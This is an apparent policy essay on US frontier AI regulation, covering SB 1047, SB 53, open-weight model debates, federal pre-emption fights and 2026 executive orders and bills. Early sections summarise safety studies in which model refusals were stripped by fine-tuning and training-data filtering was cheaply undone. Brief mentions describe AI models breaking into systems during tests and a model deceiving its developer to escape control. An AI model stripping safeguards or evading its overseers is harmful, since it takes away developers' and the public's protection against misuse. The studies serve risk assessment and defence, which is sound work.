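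In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assessed the larger model in this way before its release. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not train one from scratch. In this role, they removed the model's refusals with little loss of ability. They then trained one version to excel at biology and another at hacking, and compared both with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

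The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal tests and lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Training in hacking barely helped, and no model completed any exercise on simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field, and the company published the weights.

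The experiment shows that a developer can test some later modifications to a model without controlling the people who make them. SB 1047's protocol would have had to describe roughly this kind of test. For a model costing more than $100 million to train, a test with a budget of $1 million to $10 million would add at most a tenth to the computing cost. But the developer assessed its own work, as SB 1047 would also have allowed before release.

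Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might do better. Attackers have years to improve their methods after the developer decides to release a model. The hacking results were out of date within about a year, by which time Claude models were breaking into real systems during tests.

OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because another open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests, so the release added little to what attackers could obtain. Only part of this reasoning would have counted under SB 1047, because the bill's exclusion for information available elsewhere did not include other covered models as a source. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that if every developer looks only at the added risk, a series of small steps can bring open models to a dangerous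 level without any single release seeming responsible.

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered out training documents containing terms linked to biological threats, in some cases using a second program to identify and keep harmless ones. Their strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than unfiltered models did, but performed as well on unrelated tasks.

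The filtered models also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. They could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, for example through a search tool. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined supplying such information with further training.

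The later study of protein models by Maiwald and colleagues is less encouraging. These models learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger ones, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing data restored the lost ability, using at most about $80 of computing time even for the largest model.

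Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data and the skill to use it. The cost of recovery rose with the size of the protein models, so it might be much higher for a model large enough to fall under SB 1047, which neither study tested. But the most expensive recovery in the protein study used less than a millionth of the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Although that threshold would have protected startups, it could not have separated dangerous modifications from harmless ones.

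An assessor of open weights therefore has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and judge what the model can do without them. If it could then materially enable a critical harm, the developer's only adequate remedy may be to keep the weights private. Meta and Y Combinator were right that a serious review could block some open releases. Whether that is a defect in the law depends on how dangerous the model is and whether defenders would gain more from it than attackers.

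### Chinese models and the 2026 open letter

Even a good test has little effect on developers who do not have to take it. Two years after Andreessen Horowitz warned of Chinese competition, Chinese developers dominated open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes as the largest open-weight model. It performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of their cost. If American law discouraged American companies from publishing weights, businesses, researchers and criminals could download Chinese models instead.

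Wiener's answer that SB 1047 covered any developer doing business in California does little to address foreign laboratories that only post files online. Such a laboratory may have no office or assets in the state, and a court order could not remove the copies. American review would still be useful if an American developer had a stronger model than any in China, because publishing it would add to attackers' abilities. If Chinese models were already as capable, an assessment of added risk, like OpenAI's, would give the American company little reason to withhold its model.

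The success of Kimi K3 led some American officials to consider restrictions. A White House official accused its developer, Moonshot, of distillation, or training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Lü Qian (2026) reported in the Chinese outlet Yicai that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Kimi's enterprise business, attributed K3's gains to an original design. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers.

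Twenty-five companies and groups responded on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X, although Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with shepherding it. Several opponents of SB 1047 signed, including Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Mozilla and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI and Google had joined by July 27, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By early August, the letter had 235 signatories.

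The signatories conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would become single points of failure. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard is difficult to reconcile with review before release, since harms could be demonstrated only after the weights were public.

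Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained on July 27 why the company had not signed the letter. He said in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more. In biology, he feared wide access would help attackers more, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defense took years. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions before release.

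Both sides had a financial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and the investors fund startups that build on those models. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

According to Lü, Zuckerberg said that he was proud to support open source and that it prevented the concentration of power. The signatories ask for government support and restraint, but the letter does not oblige them to publish anything, so Meta's signature does not guarantee that it will release the weights of its strongest models.

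Amodei also doubted that restricting American users would make anyone safer, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The Next Web noted that Anthropic had made a similar argument when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, saying that comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Amodei accepted that his proposal for mandatory tests faced the same difficulty. He wrote that the tests would have to be global and include China to be effective, and he thought the Chinese government might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest.

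## From the California veto to the fight over federal law

National tests of the kind Amodei wanted would require an act of Congress. Most opponents of SB 1047 wanted Congress to act too, but mainly to stop the states from regulating. Newsom's veto had stopped only SB 1047, and other state legislatures could still pass their own bills.

### Why opponents turned to pre-emption

Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state one. Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Courts can also infer pre-emption if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law would obstruct the purpose of the federal one, or if federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state rules. A federal law may set a minimum standard that states can exceed, known as a floor, or a maximum, known as a ceiling.

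A company that offers the same model nationwide has to meet the rules of the strictest state where it does business, so even if its lobbyists defeated bills in forty-nine states, it would still have to follow the law in the fiftieth. Congress could override state laws across the country with a single act, and if the bill failed, the industry could try again the next year.

The public case for pre-emption is that complying with many different state laws is costly. States might demand different tests, audits and reporting deadlines for the same model, and a developer cannot easily train a separate version for each state. President Trump made this argument in his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which warned of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would be hardest on startups. The White House later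 added that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

Critics reply that if Congress forbids states to regulate and then cannot agree on a federal standard, developers will have no rules to follow. The first major attempt at pre-emption, in 2025, would have had this effect.

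### The ten-year moratorium

Trump had already removed the main federal rule. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, he rescinded President Biden's order requiring developers of the most advanced models to share safety test results with the government (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). The order used the same compute threshold as SB 1047 but did not let officials block a release.

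On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill containing a moratorium on state AI laws. For ten years, it would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like other technology. The moratorium would have covered state rules on hiring software, deepfakes and chatbots as well as those on catastrophic risk, and it set no federal standard to replace them.

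The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to keep the moratorium. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it to fit the Senate's rules for budget bills, making it a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money. But many Republicans objected to overriding the states. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the provision, and forty attorneys general from both parties had opposed the House version.

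Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to preserve her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and people's likenesses, but she abandoned the deal a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition to pre-emption was weaker than the vote suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed.

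Three weeks later the administration published its AI Action Plan, which tried to achieve part of the same result through spending. It recommended that federal agencies direct AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones. The plan also encouraged open-weight models and asked the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced systems for national security risks, but it did not make these evaluations a condition of release.

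### SB 53 and the December order

Newsom went ahead and signed Wiener's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, five times the figure the Assembly committee had proposed. Those companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

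SB 53 does not prohibit unsafe releases, but a company would break the law by releasing a model that its own framework says is too dangerous to release. The company can avoid this by promising less at the start, or by weakening the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days. Smaller developers that train a model above the threshold only have to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. The claim that differing state laws hurt startups most is therefore weak for this kind of law, but stronger for laws on hiring or chatbots, which can apply to companies of any size.

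The reporting duty is also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. To qualify, an incident must generally involve physical injury, an actual catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic probably would not have had to report the 2026 break-ins by its models, in which it found no attempt at concealment. SB 53 does offer one answer to the patchwork argument, because California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard.

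In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to attach pre-emption to the annual defense bill, and Trump publicly supported a single federal standard. The leaders gave up in early December because they lacked the votes. On December 11, Trump signed the order quoted above. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) places it among a series of deregulatory actions that began with the repeal of Biden's order.

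Because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws within 90 days, so that agencies could withhold some broadband funds and perhaps other grants from states that had passed them. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would pre-empt state ones.

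The task force planned to argue, among other things, that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument is harder to win against SB 53 because the Supreme Court in 2023 upheld a California law on pork that affected farmers in other states. Trump's order exempted laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI from the pre-emption that his advisers were to propose to Congress, but not from the task force's lawsuits.

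The resulting proposal, published in March 2026, was the clearest attempt to remove state rules without replacing them. According to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state regulation of AI development and to stop states from penalizing developers when other people used their models unlawfully. Midha had argued for much the same protection for developers in 2024. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute saw the framework as evidence of a "try-first" approach. But the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* points out that the White House said nothing about evaluating advanced models for safety and recommended against a new federal rulemaking body.

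The framework was only partly deregulatory. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* counts five of the framework's seven parts as calls for new federal action, on subjects such as child safety and fraud. The framework would also have let states keep their powers over consumer fraud, zoning and government use of AI. But it lacked rules for frontier development, the subject of SB 1047.

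### The reversal of 2026

The administration's position changed after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. By late May some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026). The White House prepared an order on early government access to such models and invited AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed the signing, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed version allowed 30, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

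Trump signed the order on June 2 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring a model's hacking abilities and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it went to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. This part of the order did not authorize any mandatory license or approval before release.

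Ten days later the Commerce Department used its separate power over exports against Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. A company that serves the public online cannot easily check every user's nationality, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone until July 1.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given a broad release "the green light".

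Adam Conner recounts this sequence in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies know what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's statement confirms that the government influenced the release, but not that OpenAI feared similar treatment. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects to the absence of public criteria, judicial review and limits set by Congress. Officials could favor one company over another without explaining why, and the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts.

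The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, described uncertainty over which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

SB 1047 would have been less restrictive than the federal arrangement in some respects, because it relied on published definitions and left disputes to the courts. Under the federal arrangement, a company may have to wait for permission without knowing what it must do to get it.

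Many opponents of state regulation disliked the result. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who later helped draft the AI Action Plan, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had set up an involuntary licensing system. He said that even the administration did not seem to know how a company could satisfy it. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar criticism and calls the order a significant loss for the "Sacks/accelerationist wing" of the administration. LeCun also condemned the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the limits could help Chinese competitors. Marc Andreessen's firm signed the July letter defending open weights, while he continued to finance a campaign for light federal rules.

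### Who was responsible

Supporters of review can reasonably blame the deregulators for the lack of legal procedure. Trump repealed the federal duty to report test results, his allies tried to suspend state laws, and his proposal to Congress left out safety evaluation. When Mythos alarmed officials, no statute set out how to assess a model or how a company could appeal, so they used export controls. But neither Biden's order nor SB 53 gave anyone the power to hold back a model, and the Commerce Department could still have used its own powers if SB 1047 had been in force.

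Opponents of review can blame safety advocates for demanding rules before anyone could define what a model must do to pass. Ball complained that nobody knew the requirements, much as Meta objected in 2024 to "standards that don't exist". In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, asked the Senate for binding standards and independent evaluations. The coalition did not specify in its letter what a model would have to achieve, but it argued that the government should set the standards, and governments often leave such details to a technical agency. The administration also chose to classify its own threshold, so the immature science cannot fully explain the secrecy.

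A third explanation is that the administration prefers to govern by discretion. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* treats the June order as a continuation of Trump's usual practice of bypassing ordinary rules. This explanation fits the unpublished framework and the company-by-company decisions better than the other two. Deregulation left few formal constraints on that discretion, and the lack of agreed tests made it hard for companies to challenge a decision as unreasonable.

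### Elections and pending bills

Leading the Future, a super PAC, campaigned in the 2026 midterms for light regulation and a single national rulebook. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were among its largest donors. It spent more than $8.1 million in a New York primary against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, while Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In November, a Republican whom Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million to help elect lost South Carolina's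 Senate race. Tech Influence Watch counted $79 million in spending by AI super PACs on both sides, across 68 congressional seats. WIRED's figures cover Leading the Future alone, which started with about $100 million, spent about $10 million in the general election and had just over $20 million left. Fortune found that most Republicans backed by either network had lost, but it counted only the closest races, whereas most of Leading the Future's general election money went to safe seats.

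Several proposals in Congress would replace the improvised federal system. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large developers would have to publish safety frameworks much like those under SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. For three years, the draft would pre-empt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, including frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards instead. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that general laws and many chatbot rules would survive.

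Unlike the 2025 moratorium, this draft would impose federal duties on developers in exchange for relief from state ones. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected that it would turn today's minimum standards into a federal maximum and stop states from responding to new dangers. The three-year limit only partly addresses this concern, because AI develops quickly.

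In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

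Senate negotiators were considering stronger powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Republicans John Thune and Cruz were leading the talks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The draft would also override state AI laws, so industry might get uniform national rules but also face the binding federal review that many of SB 1047's opponents had feared.

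Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer proposed a different compromise on November 19, when they released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stricter rules. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

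| Proposal | Stage | Power over developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day | Pre-empts laws on model development for three years |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September, with no published text | Government could block a release, subject to court challenge | Overrides state AI laws |
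| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November 2026 | Civil penalties and emergency authority | Allows stricter state laws |

Any bill that does not pass before the Democratic Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse. Pre-emption will remain in dispute under the new majority, since Trahan and Klobuchar have both worked on proposals that include it, and Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. In November, California published recommendations for baseline safety standards set by the state, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. If the Legislature adopts them, California will move beyond SB 53's reliance on standards that companies write for themselves, unless Congress pre-empts the law first.
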